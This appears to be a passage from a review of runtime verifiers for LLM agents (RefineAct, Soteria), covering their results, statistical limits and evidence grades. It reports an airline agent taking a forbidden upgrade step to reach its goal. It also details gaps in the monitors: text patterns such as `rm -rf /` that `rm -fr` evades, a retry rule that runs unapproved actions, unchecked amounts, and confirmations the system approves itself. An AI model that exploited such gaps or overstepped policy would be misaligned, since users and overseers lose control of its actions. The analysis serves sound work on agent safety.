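The model also lists dangerous inputs. For example, a shell command that contains `rm -rf /` must never run, while one that contains `rm -rf` needs the user's consent. These patterns match text, so they would miss `rm -fr`, which does the same thing.

The third stage takes place while the agent works. Before each action, the verifier compares the input with the dangerous patterns. It then finds the steps that use the same tool and checks whether the precondition of one of them is already on record. There are four possible verdicts:

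| Verdict | Reason | What happens | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | The precondition is on record. | The action runs. | 548 |
| Approved with constraints | The action is valid but needs consent. | RefineAct adds a confirmation, and the action runs. | 231 |
| Revision required | A precondition is missing, or the agent wants to finish too early. | The agent gets feedback and tries again. | 292 |
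| Rejected | The input matches a forbidden pattern. | The agent has to find an alternative. | 10 |

The last column counts all 1,081 verdicts in the evaluation. In the example, an agent that tries to transfer the money immediately must revise its action and check the balance first. After that, the verifier records *balance_known* and allows the transfer with a confirmation. When the agent tries to finish, the verifier checks for the last step's postcondition, *transfer_complete*.

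### Results on 144 simulated tasks

Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools, so a dangerous call does no real damage. GPT-4o scores each run for safety and helpfulness. A run fails if the agent commits a safety violation.

| Tasks | Number | Failures without RefineAct | Failures with RefineAct | Revisions that led to an approved action |
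|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 31 | 88% | 40% | 95% |
| Communication | 17 | 77% | 30% | 55% |
| Data management | 41 | 61% | 30% | 78% |
| Finance | 30 | 74% | 47% | 71% |
| Smart homes and robots | 25 | 84% | 48% | 51% |
| All | 144 | 77% | 39% | 68% |

Helpfulness rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3, so the agents didn't avoid failures simply by refusing to act. The average task took 53.8 seconds instead of 33.7. Most of the extra time went into writing the specification and the plan, which happens once per task.

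With 144 tasks, sampling error in the difference is about 11 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain a drop of 38 points. The feedback also led agents to an action the verifier approved in 198 of the 292 cases where they had to revise one, usually after they completed a missing step. GPT-4o's safety scores don't depend on the Prolog specification, so they can include harms that the specification omits, which makes them better evidence than a count of rule violations would have been.

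It is less clear how much of the gain came from verification. RefineAct's feedback draws on a plan by o1, a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, while the agent without RefineAct had no such plan. Batole and colleagues didn't test the plan without the verifier. They are also inconsistent about which model acted as the agent. The implementation section lists o1, but the evaluation section lists GPT-4o-mini for both versions. If o1 was the agent only in the version with RefineAct, some of the improvement came from using a better model. These models date from 2024, and a current agent may make fewer mistakes for a verifier to correct.

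### The obligation that RefineAct never checks

Batole and colleagues describe their plans as correct by construction with respect to the user's intent. Their own example contradicts this. The user permits the transfer only if the balance exceeds 1,000, but step 2 requires only that the agent knows the balance. In Event-B, this step would produce a guard-strengthening obligation:

Transfer, GRD: given balance_known(B), show B > 1000

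This is false, for example when B = 600. RefineAct doesn't generate the obligation, so the error goes unnoticed. The threshold appears in the Prolog goal but in neither step, and the verifier checks only the steps.

Suppose the balance is 600 and the agent correctly decides not to transfer anything. When it tries to finish, the verifier finds that *transfer_complete* is missing and returns a request for revision, with the transfer as the suggested action. If the agent tries to finish again, the feedback is more strongly worded and names the tool to call. An agent that refuses three times may stop, but if it makes the transfer, the verifier approves it even though the user had ruled it out. Batole and colleagues don't report such a run, but their published rules imply this behavior for this plan.

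A valid refinement needs a branch:

```
B := check_balance()
if B > 1000 then transfer_money(alice, 500)
else stop
```

The condition for finishing must then be "the transfer is complete or B ≤ 1000". RefineAct's two rules produce only sequences, so its plan cannot branch to handle the second case. The refinement calculus has a rule for branches that requires them to cover every case, and applying it would have exposed the omission.

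### RefineAct's other gaps

A model writes a new RefineAct specification for each task, and Prolog checks only its syntax, so nobody validates the specification. Batole and colleagues acknowledge that if it misstates the user's intent, the verifier will enforce it anyway.

The tool contracts have the same weakness, because o1 writes each tool's precondition and postcondition, and nobody proves or tests them. After an approved action, the verifier records the postcondition as a fact, but the paper doesn't describe checking it against the tool's actual result. If a look-up returned the balance of the wrong account, the verifier would still record *balance_known*.

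RefineAct also doesn't always block an action that fails its checks. After three unsuccessful attempts, the agent executes its last proposal unless that proposal is to finish the task. The study behind the "verifier tax" used the same rule. Of the 292 requests for revision, 94 didn't lead to an approved action. Most of these concerned attempts to finish early, but Batole and colleagues don't report how many of the others ended with an unapproved action running. They state that forbidden patterns must never execute, but the published retry rule makes no exception for them.

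The agent can also depart from the plan's details. The verifier finds the relevant step by the tool's name, and the paper describes no check that the recipient and amount match the planned ones. A transfer of $5,000 could therefore pass as step 2. The confirmation contains the exact call, so an attentive user would notice the wrong amount.

No user seems to have seen RefineAct's confirmations, although the lab's announcement, *RefineAct Accepted at ASE 2026* (2026), says that risky actions "prompt the user to confirm". In the paper, RefineAct writes each confirmation itself and adds it to the record of the run with a statement of approval. The paper mentions no real or simulated user who could have refused. RefineAct did this for 231 actions, 21% of the total.

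The lack of a user may also have affected the results. If GPT-4o mistook these statements for the user's consent, it would have scored some risky actions as safe. Removing the statements and scoring the runs again could test this. A better test would add a simulated user who knows what the instruction meant and refuses actions that don't match it.

### Zero violations of the monitor's own rules

Soteria's figure of no violations on 207 tasks and RefineAct's figure of 39% of tasks still failed measure different things. Soteria's evaluation counts violations of the same rules its monitor enforces, so if the monitor works, the count is zero whatever the rules are.

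For example, if the shop's approval limit were mistyped as 500 instead of 50, the agent could refund 80 without asking anyone, and the evaluation would report no violations. It would also report none if the author deleted every rule.

The number of violations is informative when the monitor doesn't control the agent. Without enforcement, GPT-5.4-mini committed 29 violations on the 50 airline tasks, which shows that there were violations to prevent.

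He and colleagues looked for mistakes in the rules themselves by checking, clause by clause, that every enforceable policy rule about changing data had a formal counterpart. They still had to correct and add rules while auditing the results. Since the same tasks helped reveal these errors, results on those tasks can't show how many errors remain. Measuring that would take a fixed specification and a new set of tasks.

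An independent measure can miss harm too. When the airline agent upgraded a reservation to business class in order to cancel it, the benchmark gave full credit because the final database was correct. A comparison of final states can't detect a forbidden step along the way.

A better evaluation of the shop's refund agent would combine several sources of evidence. Staff who know the policy but haven't seen the formal rules could review complete traces without knowing which system produced them. The finance department could compare the payment provider's ledger with what customers paid. Customer complaints and later reversals of refunds would show harms that neither group had anticipated. Each confirmed case should be diagnosed as a missing rule, a false contract, a departure from the plan or a faulty checker.

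### The rule of three

Even an independent test with no failures gives only an upper limit on how often the agent fails. Suppose the agent fails each task with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

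The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a failure rate below 0.1%, the exact formula gives 2,995 tasks and the approximation gives 3,000.

| Independent tasks without a failure | Failure rate that the test rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 144 | 2.1% or more |
| 207 | 1.4% or more |
| 300 | 1% or more |
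| 3,000 | 0.1% or more |
| 30,000 | 0.01% or more |

If independent reviewers had found no harm in Soteria's 207 tasks, the true rate of harm could still be 1.4%. At that rate, an airline agent making 100,000 booking changes a day would make 1,400 harmful ones. A limit of 0.1% would still allow 100 harmful changes a day.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. 3,000 tasks made by changing the names in 30 templates may provide little more evidence than 30 tasks would. A new model version is a new agent, so earlier results don't automatically apply to it. Attackers choose their requests, so results from a random sample don't put an upper bound on their success rate.

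Reviewers miss some failures. If they notice a fraction d of them, supporting a claim that the failure rate is below p takes about 3 / (p × d) tasks with no failures noticed. If reviewers notice half of all failures, a claim of less than 0.1% needs 6,000 such tasks. If one failure occurs, the same claim needs about 4,700 tasks in total, even with perfect reviewers. The developer has to choose the number of tasks in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the results look good will sometimes succeed by luck.

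A proof reduces the amount of testing needed because it covers every result that the tool contracts allow. The developer can then concentrate on the assumptions, such as whether send_refund follows its contract. Random testing is inefficient for rare events. If 1 in 10,000 calls times out, a test of 3,000 calls has only a 26% chance of including a timeout. Causing timeouts deliberately and checking what happened to the money is better.

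### How strong the published evidence is

Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence behind the field's main claims. They followed PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews, and searched six databases between 20 and 29 May 2026. One reviewer screened 71 records and included 38 studies.

In September, three of the paper's authors checked the screening on 37 records from a repeated search. They agreed on 32, with an agreement score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But they found 11 relevant papers that the review had not included, 10 of which had appeared before the original search. All three also judged that three of the included papers were out of scope. Nobody repeated the later stages, in which the reviewer read full papers and extracted their data.

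Claims are graded with an adapted version of GRADE, a system from medical research. Each claim starts at "high" and drops one level for each of four problems: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions far from real use, and imprecise figures. The lowest level is "very low".

| Claim | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark. | 16 agents, 2,000 test cases | Moderate |
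| Over 90% of models' temporal-logic formulas have correct syntax. | At least 4 studies | Moderate |
| Between 24.8% and 34.2% of PDDL translations have the right meaning. | 1 benchmark | Very low |
| Run-time enforcement achieves full compliance in closed domains. | 2 studies | Very low |
| Static checks find faults in workflow graphs in under a second. | 1 study, 18 workflows | Very low |
| A probabilistic monitor can warn 15.84 seconds before a violation without false alarms. | 1 study, 2 domains | Very low |
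| Enforcement lowers the rate of safe success. | 1 study | Very low |
| Self-critique improves a model's plans by about 20%. | 1 study | Very low |
| Dafny proofs succeed in 86% of cases with one method. | 1 study | Very low |

A grade of "very low" means that larger studies would probably produce substantially different figures, not that the claim is false. The grades are fairly generous, because GRADE's own guidelines start observational studies at "low". Under that stricter rule, none of the nine claims would reach "moderate".

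The two "moderate" claims offer little support for certified plans. The claim about syntax rests partly on three papers that the authors judged out of scope because they translate general English requirements and involve no agent plans. The claim about safety scores comes from a 2024 benchmark, so it doesn't describe current models.

Neither RefineAct nor Soteria is among the 38 studies, but the same criteria can apply to both. RefineAct's drop from 77% to 39% comes from one study with simulated tools and models from a single company, and Batole and colleagues give no confidence interval, so it ranks "very low". Soteria's gain in task success would rank one level higher, at "low", because He and colleagues published their code, tested models from three companies and repeated one comparison five times. For it to rank higher still, another team would have to reproduce the gain with tools and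 tasks close to real use.
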